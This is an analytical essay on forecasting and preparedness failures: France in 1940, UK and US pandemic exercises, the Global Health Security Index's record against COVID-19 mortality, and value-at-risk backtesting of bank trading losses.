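Historians give different reasons for France's defeat in 1940. In *The Seeds of Disaster* (1985), Robert Doughty blames the French army's doctrine, arguing that officers trained for a slow, centralised battle and could not react when the Germans moved faster than French orders could travel.

In *Imagining War* (1997), Elizabeth Kier traces that doctrine to the army's own culture. Left-wing politicians distrusted a professional army and in 1928 reduced conscription to one year. The army's leaders took it for granted that one-year conscripts could fight only defensively and under tight control. Kier's account fits with Doughty's, because she explains the origin of the doctrine and he describes its effects. Her emphasis on culture is supported by the army's response to an earlier cut in service, in 1905. Officers then taught conscripts to charge, so short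 service did not by itself lead to a defensive doctrine.

Ernest May disagrees with them more directly. In *Strange Victory* (2000), he argues that the Allies had forces good enough to win and lost because they misjudged where the attack would come. German planners studied how the French were likely to react and counted on a slow response. French leaders considered less carefully what the Germans might do, although their intelligence services had collected signs of an attack through the Ardennes.

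The fighting in central Belgium supports May's case. At Gembloux, on 14 and 15 May, French infantry and artillery stopped two German armoured divisions. They used the same doctrine as the French at Sedan, but they were good troops in the place where Gamelin had expected the attack. At Sedan, however, the French knew by the evening of 13 May where the Germans were crossing and still reacted too slowly, as Doughty would predict. The doctrine seems to have been adequate when the attack matched the planned scenario, but very bad for recovering when it didn't.

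Kiesling doubts that "intelligence failure" is the right term. French intelligence officers insisted in their memoirs that they had known what the Germans were doing, but she points out that information nobody acted on was only "knowable" rather than known. This is a fair objection to the idea that another report would have saved France. It does not show that Gamelin lacked an answer to the threat, because he could have left the reserve where it was.

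### Preparing for the previous war

The common saying that generals lose because they prepare for the previous war fits the French army of 1940 fairly well, since its leaders had built their doctrine on the battles of 1918. It does not fit 1914, because a French army that had prepared for a repeat of the most recent war between major powers, in Manchuria, would have had more trenches, heavy guns and shells.

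The saying also can't be used to predict which lesson an army will take from a war. German officers had fought in the same trenches as the French, and many of them concluded that small units could break through a defended line if they kept moving without waiting for orders. Preparing for the last event also sometimes helps, as South Korea found when a second coronavirus arrived less than five years after MERS. The French of the 1930s had learned something true about firepower, and it served them well at Gembloux. Their mistake was to assume they would have a week to respond to an attack through the Ardennes, which the First World War had given them little reason to expect.

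## Exercises held before the disasters

Governments and armies rehearse for emergencies by giving officials or officers a fictional emergency and recording what they do. The reports on these exercises are useful evidence because they are written before the real disaster, so hindsight can't shape their findings.

### Rehearsing a plan and testing its scenario

Most exercises rehearse a plan within the scenario it was written for. In the town with the flood wall, the council would announce that the river was rising and check that the siren sounded and the shelters opened. The drill might reveal a missing key, but the council could not learn from it that a thunderstorm would flood the streets while the river was low. To learn that, someone would have to test the scenario itself, either by choosing a different event or by leaving open something the plan takes for granted, such as six hours' warning.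 Planners can check for this beforehand by asking if any outcome of the exercise would change their picture of the disaster.

Four recent pandemic exercises differ in how much they left open:

| Exercise | Players | Disease | Where play began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, UK, February 2016 | 32 participants, for one day | MERS | Three patients in hospital, rising to 50 cases |
| Cygnus, UK, October 2016 | About 950, over three days | Influenza | Seventh week, near the peak |
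| Crimson Contagion, US, August 2019 | 19 federal bodies, 12 states and 87 hospitals, over four days | Influenza | 47 days into the outbreak |
| Pegasus, UK, autumn 2025 | Thousands, on three main days | An enterovirus | Emergence of the virus |

### Cygnus

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), which the agency had completed by July 2017, describes a simulated outbreak of "swan flu" that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. A vaccine was on order but had not arrived. Most players worked from their usual desks and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Eight people playing journalists rang them for comment and wrote news stories.

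The designers started the exercise in week seven, so it didn't test containment. In their timeline, officials had stopped giving preventive antivirals to patients' households three weeks before play began. Players only had to cope with the pandemic, and they found that they couldn't. The agency concluded that the UK's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands" of a severe pandemic, although one of its regional offices had announced during the exercise that the UK was "well prepared for Swan Flu". Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could take them. On the first day, players considered rationing hospital treatment by patients' chances of benefiting, but they had only draft proposals for doing so and no plan for telling the public.

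According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a ministerial committee agreed after the exercise, in February 2017, that planners should describe pandemics with different characteristics, study more radical ways to control transmission, and consider encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home. The exercise had therefore led people to look beyond the scenario it was based on. But the work plan that officials wrote in April left out all three ideas, and the committee never met again.

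The board in charge of the work did not meet for a year from November 2018. Many of its staff had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, testified that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 people it could redeploy. The extra staff probably helped, but they could not replace the unfinished plans. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete. The Inquiry doubts that Yellowhammer was the main cause of the delay, since the board was already going to miss its 2018 deadline.

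### Alice

Eight months before Cygnus, England's chief medical officer commissioned a coronavirus exercise. Davies (2016) told participants she wanted to explore how the health system would respond to an outbreak like South Korea's. In Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016), 60 people return from Saudi Arabia, and ten days later three of them turn up at different hospitals with flu-like symptoms. The outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

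MERS had no vaccine or antiviral treatment, so the players spent much of the day on testing, tracing and isolation. They could not agree on whether to hold people in hotels, as South Korea had done, or on what to do with contacts who had no symptoms. NHS staff pointed out that there was no systematic way to sample people outside hospital.

The players listed twelve actions, including a plan to expand testing, a live database of contacts, a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation, and the briefing on South Korea that nobody wrote. In the agency's report, the column for who would carry out each action is blank; the health department was supposed to fill it in. Wormald, the department's most senior official, testified that staff had partly carried out some of the actions. When someone asked under freedom of information law what had happened to each action, UKHSA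 (2023) replied that it held only some of the information. Government records show no minister receiving the report before December 2020.

Alice came closer than Cygnus to testing the founding scenario because its designers chose a different disease, but they still assumed that any outbreak other than influenza would be small. Alice's scenario had 50 cases, compared with 2,000 to 10,000 in the government's own 2016 risk assessment, and 650 contacts, compared with about 17,000 people quarantined in South Korea. A disease with Alice's lack of treatments and Cygnus's number of patients would have been much like Covid-19. The same agency ran both exercises in the same year, yet the Inquiry found that nobody there or in the health department considered them together and asked how the UK might stop such a disease.

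### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the Crimson Contagion exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019, after two smaller exercises and a seminar. The players faced a new strain of H7N9 bird flu that spread easily between people. Many of the main findings in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) concern law, money and supplies, and would apply to almost any pandemic.

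HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It also lacked the more than $10 billion it would need immediately for vaccines and other supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or protective equipment, and foreign factories could not fill the gap because every country would be buying at once. States did not know which channels to use to request federal help. Schools closed at different times, which confused the players.

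HHS had written a draft by October 2019, and Robert Kadlec, the official in charge, dated his summary of the findings 9 December. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, later reported that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. This criticism is fair for the easier lessons, such as telling states where to send requests, but less fair for those about factories, because the United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case only about five months after the exercise.

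One finding about funding also proved too pessimistic. HHS expected that the federal disaster fund would probably not be available, because the law did not count an influenza pandemic as a major disaster. The players treated this limit as fixed, but in March 2020 the president got round it by declaring an emergency under the same law, and the fund paid for part of the response.

### The 1938 map exercise

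In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat, who was due to command the French Second Army in a war, played out a German advance through the Ardennes on a map. This tested the French army's assumption that it would have a week to respond to such an attack. In the usual account he estimated that the Germans would reach the Meuse in 60 hours, and in May 1940 they took about 57. Other officers accused him of pessimism. He pointed out weaknesses in the frontier defences that December and planned improvements the following April, but work had hardly started when war broke out.

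The story is less well documented than the pandemic exercises. Writers usually tell it in a sentence or two, without the exercise papers that would show what forces Prételat assumed or why his critics disagreed. They also differ on what he was forecasting. Some say he came within three hours of the time the Germans needed to break through the defences. But the crossing at Sedan began on the afternoon of 13 May, about 80 hours after the invasion, so a 60-hour forecast of that would have been about 20 hours too short. Either way, he was much closer than the officers who expected a week.

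Prételat had not predicted the German plan, which did not exist in 1938. The French army's own study of its interwar training, *Entraînement armée française pendant l'Entre-deux-guerres* (Armée de Terre, 2019), stresses how great a risk the Germans took in the Ardennes. French commanders therefore had some reason to think an attack there unlikely. But Prételat's result was evidence against their belief that they would have time to respond if one came. They could have acted on that result by finishing the bunkers at Sedan or keeping a reserve within two days' march, even if they still thought an attack unlikely.

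### Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus was the first British exercise on this scale since Cygnus. It simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The players worked through the disease's emergence, containment and mitigation on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, so they could try to stop it, which the Cygnus players could not. All 38 of England's local resilience forums, the partnerships that handle emergencies in their areas, were invited to take part by filling in a workbook. Only eight forums had joined Cygnus.

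The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) acknowledges that the Pegasus scenario used a single disease, but promises lessons "applicable across a range of diseases and modes of transmission". The earlier exercises partly support this claim. Players raised protective equipment and public communication in both Alice and Cygnus, so some problems recur whatever the disease. But they discussed quarantine at length in Alice and had no occasion to in Cygnus. Lessons about who decides and how information travels will probably carry over from an enterovirus to influenza, but numbers of tests, masks and beds may not. The department could test this by repeating parts of Pegasus with a different disease.

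Even a good performance in Exercise Pegasus would not have shown that the country was ready. In *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, Marsh (2025) told NHS England's board that the organisers were not assessing all pandemic arrangements and had picked elements with "a reasonable prospect of useful learning".

Outsiders can't yet check the claim against the findings, because the government had apparently not published its report by early December 2026, more than a year after the main exercise ended. Dalton (2025), in *Disease Control*, said that one report would cover every phase, including a final one on recovery. Hansard (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the recovery phase would take place in the summer and the report would follow in the winter. The Inquiry had recommended publication within three months of an exercise's conclusion, though the government can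 argue that Pegasus did not conclude until the recovery phase.

### How far to trust an exercise

Players in an exercise know that nobody will die. In Cygnus they considered mass burials and rationed treatment, and the agency admitted that they had relied on "unsubstantiated assumptions" about how the public would react. The players had no rolling news to deal with and went home at night. Many had also seen the scenario months earlier, and some organisations wrote or revised their plans just before the exercise. They were probably better prepared than they would have been in a real emergency, so their poor results are stronger evidence than good results would have been.

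Designers also partly determine an exercise's result when they choose its assumptions. The Cygnus designers told players that water, power and fuel supplies would hold, and that extra staff absence would peak at about 20%. Elsewhere they asked players to plan for 30 to 35%, and the Department for Work and Pensions used 50%. An office that copes with 20% of its staff absent may fail at 50%, so a claim to have coped is hard to interpret without the assumed absence rate.

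The designers of the Crimson Contagion exercise chose a severe influenza in order to strain the system. According to *Crimson Contagion*, an online summary, the draft report put the toll at 110 million infections and 586,000 deaths. HuffPost found "eerie similarities" between the exercise and the real pandemic. People easily mistake a scenario's assumptions for predictions, but a death toll close to the real one would not show that the designers had foreseen anything.

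Ignored warnings are also easy to find after a disaster. The Inquiry's timeline lists 13 key exercises between 2003 and 2018, and Alice and Cygnus alone produced 34 actions and lessons. Critics seldom mention the two Cygnus lessons on distributing influenza antivirals, which were no use against Covid-19. If the pandemic had been influenza, they might have quoted those two and overlooked the lessons from Alice.

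The warnings about containment are harder to dismiss as a lucky pick, because players in several exercises repeated them. In June 2003, after SARS reached Britain, players in Exercise Shipshape stressed contact tracing and quarantine. That December, players in Northern Ireland asked for more discussion of how to prevent the initial spread. Contact tracing and quarantine came up again in Exercise Alice in 2016. To judge whether officials were careless to shelve this advice, we would need to know how many equally firm recommendations they shelved without harm, and exercise reports do not record that.

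## Cross-country statistics on the Global Health Security Index and COVID-19 deaths

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, about two months before the first reports of Covid-19. They scored 195 countries and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both soon had far more Covid-19 deaths per person than many lower-ranked countries, and researchers began to test whether the scores had any relation to how countries fared in the pandemic.

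### How the index worked

Rose, Paterra and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked for the organisations behind the index, explain its scoring in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes*. The scorers answered 140 questions about each country from public information available at the end of July 2019. They grouped the answers into six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting and reporting them, responding rapidly, treating the sick, complying with international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers conditions such as political stability and inequality. Each country's score, from 0 to 100, was a weighted sum of the categories.

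The United States scored 83.5 and the United Kingdom 77.9, against a world average of about 40. The publishers called countries scoring at least 66.7 "most prepared" but concluded that no country was fully prepared.

Anyone can check a score based on public information, but it is easier for a scorer to confirm that a plan exists than to judge whether it would work. The UK had the world's highest score for rapid response, 91.9, while its pandemic strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. The government did not publish its critical report on Exercise Cygnus until 2020, so the scorers could not have used it.

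### The early tests

In the first months of the pandemic, countries with higher index scores tended to report more deaths per million, the opposite of what would be expected if preparedness saves lives. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1, between index scores and reported deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Aitken and colleagues (2020) reported a similar finding, describing the index in their paper's title as predictive of the Covid-19 burden, "but in the opposite direction".

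Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using data as of 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries separately by cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand people and the share of patients who had recovered, then combined the four ranks. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the index, came first. The United States came 32nd, the UK 35th and the Netherlands, third in the world on the index, came last. The correlation between the index ranking and the combined ranking was −0.41, so countries that ranked higher on the index tended to rank lower on their pandemic response.

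The recovery rate, one of the four measures, was nearly worthless. It came out at 124% for New Zealand and less than half of 1% for the UK, which reflects how governments kept records more than how patients fared. But leaving it out would not make the index look more accurate, because Sweden, the UK and the Netherlands would still be the bottom three.

The date of the comparison mattered more. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) followed the major European Union countries and the UK over time. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between index scores and reported deaths per person was 0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. The early comparisons probably measured, in part, which countries the virus had reached first.

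### Who counts deaths, and who is old

Governments also differ greatly in the share of Covid-19 deaths they record. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, divided the deaths that countries had reported by the end of 2021 by an estimate of the true number. The share was 74.6% in high-income countries and 8.8% in sub-Saharan African countries. At those rates, if the disease killed 1,000 people per million in one country from each group, the official tolls would be 746 and 88 per million, and the country with better laboratories and records would appear to have done about eight times worse.

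Age distorts the comparison in the same direction. About 80% of the people who died of Covid-19 were 60 or older, and the rich countries that score well on the index have more people of that age.

These distortions matter most in worldwide comparisons. They explain Abbey and colleagues' findings on OECD countries less well, because most of those countries have old populations and fairly good death records. Timing probably mattered more in these countries.

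### The comparative mortality ratio

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to remove both distortions for 183 countries. To deal with undercounting, they used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times. They took estimates for 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME).

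To deal with age, they calculated a comparative mortality ratio. It compares a country's excess deaths with the number it would have had if people of each age had died of Covid-19 at the American rate:

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ (u₁ × p₁ + u₂ × p₂ + …)

Here u₁ is the American Covid-19 death rate in the youngest age group, p₁ is the number of people of that age in the country, and the sum runs over all age groups. A ratio below 1 means the country had fewer deaths than it would have had at American death rates.

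Suppose that Covid-19 killed 1 in 1,000 Americans under 65 and 10 in 1,000 of those aged 65 or over. Two imaginary countries of 10 million people might then compare like this:

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 8 million | 9.5 million |
| People aged 65 or over | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| Deaths expected at American rates | 8,000 + 20,000 = 28,000 | 9,500 + 5,000 = 14,500 |
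| Excess deaths | 21,000 | 17,400 |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 0.75 | 1.2 |

The older country lost more people, but it did much better than the younger one for a population of its age.

Before this adjustment, the correlation between index scores and excess death rates was 0.11, too small to distinguish from chance, while the correlation with the comparative mortality ratio was −0.39. Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for national income and found that a country five points higher on the index had a ratio 0.21 lower on average. The ratio for the world as a whole was 1.79. Using any of 21 other countries as the reference instead of the United States produced almost the same ratios, though all 21 were in Europe, North America or north-east Asia.

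A correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. If the estimates of excess deaths are right, that is a respectable result for a single score covering so many capacities.

### How much depends on the estimates

When Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist, the relationship disappeared. Those estimates and IHME's differ most for countries with low scores. For countries scoring below 40, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times the WHO's.

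Many of these countries do not have reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. If the modelers assume more deaths where health services are weak, that assumption produces part of the correlation between preparedness and deaths. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the two sets of estimates other than IHME's may repeat the undercounting in official Covid-19 figures because they follow those figures more closely. They cite a postmortem study in Zambia that found ten times as many Covid-19 deaths as the official figures. This is a fair argument for IHME's estimates, but the main result still depends on which model is used in the places with the least data.

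Two other doubts are less serious. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, whose scorers already knew how the pandemic was going, but the 2019 scores gave nearly identical results. Three of the eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and another, Jennifer Nuzzo, had co-written the index's 2021 report. They declared no competing interests despite their obvious stake in the answer, but they did report the failure in the abstract with the other estimates.

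### Islands and rich countries

In 2025 a New Zealand team, Boyd, Baker and Wilson, tested the 2019 scores again in *The Global Health Security Index*. They analysed islands separately because an island can close its borders more easily. Among the other countries, higher scores were associated with fewer excess deaths after the team adjusted for age, income and corruption. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, ten more points on the index predicted about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000. The scores did not predict excess deaths among islands, but islands lost far fewer people on average, 59 per 100,000 compared with 193 elsewhere.

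Border closures are a likely reason. In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, a related 2025 study, Boyd, Baker and colleagues found that islands that kept the strictest border restrictions for longer had lower excess mortality. But being an island was not enough by itself, since the UK, which the team counted as one, did not do well.

The study's statistical model accounts for 48% of the variation among non-island countries, but the index explains only part of that because the model also includes income and corruption. The death figures again came from a project led by IHME, so the study does not establish which death estimates are most accurate.

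*Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong*, a 2026 post about the team's research, concludes that analysts should look for errors when a result contradicts well-founded expectations. That is good advice, but they should check the results they expected just as hard. If they stop correcting the data as soon as the correlation turns negative, they will overstate how well preparedness works.

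Dieleman and colleagues argued in 2024 that studies of preparedness must properly account for national income. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, give the clearest evidence of why this matters. They used only 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, so they did not have to estimate missing deaths. Across all these countries, higher index scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When they separated advanced from emerging economies, the relationship weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years.

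Advanced economies averaged 58 points on the index and emerging ones 47. If the advanced economies also had fewer excess deaths for other reasons, such as better hospitals, higher scores would go with fewer deaths across all the countries even if scores and deaths were unrelated within each group. However, splitting 59 countries in two leaves groups so small that a modest effect is hard to detect. Jang and colleagues have shown that it is difficult to separate a high score from general prosperity, but they have not shown that preparation does not help a rich country.

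### Three complaints about the index

Critics say that the index ranked the wrong countries highest, that its scores have no predictive value, and that its compilers left out what mattered most. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

The top ranks were a bad guide to results. After the adjustment for age, the United States had the 41st lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries. A defender of the index could reply that the United States still had the best laboratories but failed to use them well. That reply is harder to make for the UK, which got the top score in rapid response but had no system for large-scale testing and tracing. But these two cases are weak evidence of how well the index rated the other 193 countries.

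The scores probably do help predict which countries would lose more people, but national income may have predicted much of the same difference. There is little evidence that the scores can predict which rich countries would do better than others. The claim that they have no predictive value is too strong, since it rests mainly on early tests whose result reversed in Europe within about a year. It is also too strong to say that later studies have vindicated the index, because that depends on which death estimates are right.

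The complaint about omissions is partly mistaken, because the 2021 edition includes government effectiveness, public confidence in government and trust in medical advice in its risk environment category. Government effectiveness had the strongest correlation with the mortality ratio of any item Ledesma and colleagues reported, at −0.60. The correlation was −0.37 for public confidence in government, −0.22 for trust in medical advice and −0.03 for emergency response operations, which sound much more like preparedness.

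| Category | US world rank, 2019 | UK world rank, 2019 | Correlation of 2021 scores with mortality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 1 | 10 | −0.32 |
| Detection and reporting | 1 | 6 | −0.25 |
| Rapid response | 2 | 1 | −0.34 |
| Health system | 1 | 11 | −0.29 |
| International norms | 1 | 2 | −0.21 |
| Risk environment | 19 | 26 | −0.59 |

The United States and the UK were therefore weakest in the category most closely related to deaths. It was also the only category still related to deaths when the WHO's and The Economist's estimates were used. The index measured something important in this category, but combined it with five others that were less closely related to deaths.

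Ledesma and colleagues tested each category separately, so the association they found for the risk environment may be due to something else. Jang and colleagues tested all six categories together for 2021 and found that two of them, the risk environment and early detection, were significantly associated with excess mortality.

The 2019 index left out some important factors. Rose and colleagues found that countries with less perceived corruption and more social cohesion, neither of which the index covered, had fewer excess deaths. Being an island was associated with about 121 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people by the 500th day of a country's outbreak.

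Countries also scored higher on one item in the index if they had avoided restricting trade and travel because of earlier diseases, or had followed international rules when they did so. This scoring was based on the assumption, shared by many health officials, that such restrictions do more economic harm than good. In the analysis by Rose and colleagues, each extra point on this item was associated with 0.77 more excess deaths per 100,000 people in the first 100 days. Ledesma and colleagues found almost no relationship, so the evidence that the item rewarded the wrong policy is suggestive at best.

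Results for single items are generally fragile. Rose and colleagues found that countries with better scores for political and security risk had more deaths, while Ledesma and colleagues found fewer. The two teams used different death estimates and adjusted for different things. Rose and colleagues also chose their items by repeatedly dropping those with the weakest statistical support, which tends to make the remaining items look more reliable than they are.

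Mahajan (2021), in *Casualties of preparedness*, argues that better indicators and more data would not have fixed the index, because its compilers worked from a narrow idea of health security as technical infrastructure for detecting and containing disease. The BMJ analysis *Explaining covid-19 performance* also lists ten factors behind the index's failure to predict national responses, including its neglect of political context and civil society. Most of the index fits Mahajan's description, but the risk environment results count against her view that better indicators would not have helped, because the compilers already had the most informative item. Giving that item more weight would have been an easy improvement, though nobody could have known the right weight before the pandemic.

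### What a preparedness score should predict

In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue that the critics applied the wrong test, because these scores exist to help governments find and fill gaps. The capacities they measure are necessary for a good response but do not guarantee one, because leaders may fail to use them and the public may not cooperate. Stoto and colleagues add that countries can hold each other accountable for having laboratories but not for having good leaders. They also doubt that a death toll alone can represent success in a crisis that went through several phases and also did social and economic harm.

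Rose and colleagues compare the index to a fire inspection. An inspector can check that the alarms work but cannot know whether people will leave the building when they hear one.

This is a good answer to anyone who expected the United States to have the fewest deaths because it had the highest score, but it is a weaker defence of the index in general. Governments pay for laboratories and plans because they expect them to reduce harm, so a higher score should predict some reduction in harm. The index could never be shown to be wrong if every bad result could be blamed on leadership.

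The claim that the capacities are necessary can be checked against countries' records in the pandemic. In 2019 the United States ranked first in the world for detection and reporting, with 98.2 points, while Iceland ranked 104th, with 37.2. By 15 May 2020 Iceland had done 166 tests per thousand people, more than any other country that Abbey and colleagues examined, and the United States had done 32. Testing a large share of the population is easier in a country as small as Iceland, but Iceland managed it without a high score beforehand. New Zealand ranked 107th for detection and still had one of the lowest death rates in the group. Rose and colleagues found evidence that some countries built missing capacities during the pandemic, and they cite reports that New Zealand chose a strategy that avoided straining its weak points. A country may therefore need a capacity during a crisis but not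 beforehand, if it has time to build it.

A better test of the index would compare each score with the task it describes. A country that scores well for detection should find a larger share of its infections, and one that scores well for response should be able to trace contacts quickly. Deaths depend on many factors, so they are a poor measure of any single capacity. Ledesma and colleagues' 2024 paper found that, after adjusting for income, a score 10% higher was associated with a share of infections detected that was about 15% higher. This result also relies on IHME's estimate of the true number of infections, but it is better evidence that the index measures a real ability than a correlation with deaths would be.

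The argument over prediction has continued. The Independent Panel's *Monitoring Pandemic Readiness* (2025) quotes an October 2020 warning from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international watchdog, that "current measures of preparedness are not predictive". In July 2026 the index's compilers released a version for Africa that does not rank countries. Their report, GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026), has a section headed "Measuring capacities not predicting outcomes". In that section they write that most countries with strong capacities had lower death rates in the pandemic, but they do not mention there that this depends on whose estimates one uses.

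The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa's Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026) reports that the average score of the 54 African countries rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5. Detection and reporting improved most, by 20 points. The risk environment score did worst, falling by 1.7 points. Risk environment was the category most closely related to Covid-19 deaths, and would be again if the next pandemic were similar.

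## Testing value-at-risk forecasts against bank losses

Banks forecast their trading losses every working day and find out within a day whether they were right. A large bank makes about 250 such comparisons a year, while pandemic planners may wait decades for one. The usual forecast is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has a set probability of not exceeding over a set period. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, the bank should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Bankers call such a day an exception.

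### Two ways to calculate VaR

One method assumes that daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. On that curve, only 1% of outcomes fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Suppose a portfolio is worth $1 billion, its average daily return is about zero, and its daily volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) is 1%, or $10 million. Its 99% VaR is then 2.33 × $10 million, or $23.3 million.

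The other method, historical simulation, does not use the bell curve. The bank takes the market movements of, say, the past 500 days, calculates how much each day's movements would make or lose on its current positions, and ranks the 500 results. One percent of 500 is five, so VaR is roughly the fifth-largest loss. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large American banks, three of which used the standard version of this method. The five banks used between one and five years of past data, about three on average.

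With either method, the bank assumes that the near future will resemble the period its data came from, and that different markets will keep moving together or separately as they did then. If two positions each have a VaR of $10 million and move independently, their combined VaR is about $14 million under the normal method, but it rises to $20 million if they start to fall together. The bank also assumes that it can sell or hedge its positions quickly. If it needs a month to find a buyer, it may suffer a month of losses, but a one-day VaR covers only the first day.

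### The Basel rules of 1996

In January 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors that sets international standards, agreed to let banks use their own VaR models to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose money. Banks had to calculate a 99% VaR over ten days and hold at least three times that amount. Many estimated the ten-day figure by multiplying their one-day VaR by the square root of ten. For the $1 billion portfolio, this method gives a ten-day VaR of about $74 million and a capital requirement of $221 million.

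Banks might have been tempted to report a low value-at-risk (VaR), so the Basel Committee added a backtest. Its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) tells supervisors to count a bank's exceptions, the days when its loss exceeded its VaR, over the latest 250 trading days. They use one-day VaR because a bank's positions change too much over ten days for a fair comparison.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
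|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85, unless the bank can show that its model is sound |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 |

The Committee used three zones because 250 days are too few to separate good models from bad ones reliably. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions. A model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. Both figures assume that exceptions are independent, meaning that an exception today does not make one tomorrow more likely.

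The Committee acknowledged that no VaR model would be "immune" to a change in how markets behave, since every model relies on past behaviour. It also advised that a bank would not necessarily have to redesign its model after an unexpected bout of high volatility. This was fair to the modellers, but it gave banks an excuse for exceptions in the conditions that capital is meant to cover.

### What happens when volatility triples

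Suppose the bank with the $1 billion portfolio sets its VaR at 2.33% while daily volatility is 1%, and volatility then rises to 3%. A loss of 2.33% is now 0.78 standard deviations below the average. If returns are normally distributed, the chance of a larger loss on a given day is about 22%. If the bank doesn't update its VaR, it should expect about 55 exceptions in 250 days instead of 2.5.

Updating the data only partly corrects the forecast. If the bank uses historical simulation with a three-year window, then after three months of high volatility about 60 of its 750 days come from the new conditions. Its VaR will have risen to about 3.5%, half the accurate figure of 7%, and the bank will still have an exception about one day in eight.

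If a bank's risk tripled while its VaR stayed the same, the backtest would detect the problem slowly. Ten exceptions would take about nine weeks on average to accumulate, and supervisors formally count them only once a quarter. They would then raise the multiplier from three to four, which would increase the required capital by only a third.

### The banks' records in 1998 and 2007

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001) released the first public test of banks' actual forecasts several years before the financial crisis. Their paper, *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, which the Journal of Finance published in 2002, compared daily VaR with daily results at six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Accurate models would have produced about 36 exceptions, but the banks had 16. Fourteen of those came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted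 on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed.

The banks' forecasts were therefore too high most of the time and too low when markets were in trouble. Berkowitz and O'Brien suggest several reasons for the high forecasts. Banks counted fee income in their daily results but left it out of VaR, which made their results look better than forecast. Some added up the VaRs of different departments as if all would have their worst day together. Supervisors also penalised banks for too many exceptions but never for too few. At a central bank conference in June 2001, a discussant from the European Central Bank answered the question in the paper's title with "very inaccurate!" (Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*).

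O'Brien and Szerszeń found the same pattern on a larger scale. They had daily records from five banks, which began in the early 2000s for most of the banks and ran through the crisis, which they date from June 2007.

| Bank | Exceptions before June 2007 | Exceptions in the crisis | Crisis rate per 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% of days | 4.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 25 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 8.5 |
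| 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 13 |
| 5 | No comparable figure | 2.7% | 7 |

The banks' VaRs were roughly twice as large as they needed to be before the crisis but much too small during it, when exceptions (days when the loss exceeded VaR) came in clusters at most of the banks. At Bank 2, one day's loss exceeded the forecast by about 38 times the bank's average VaR for the period. Yet for all but one of the banks, the exception rate over the whole period was not significantly different from the expected 1%, so someone who looked only at that rate would have judged most of these forecasts accurate.

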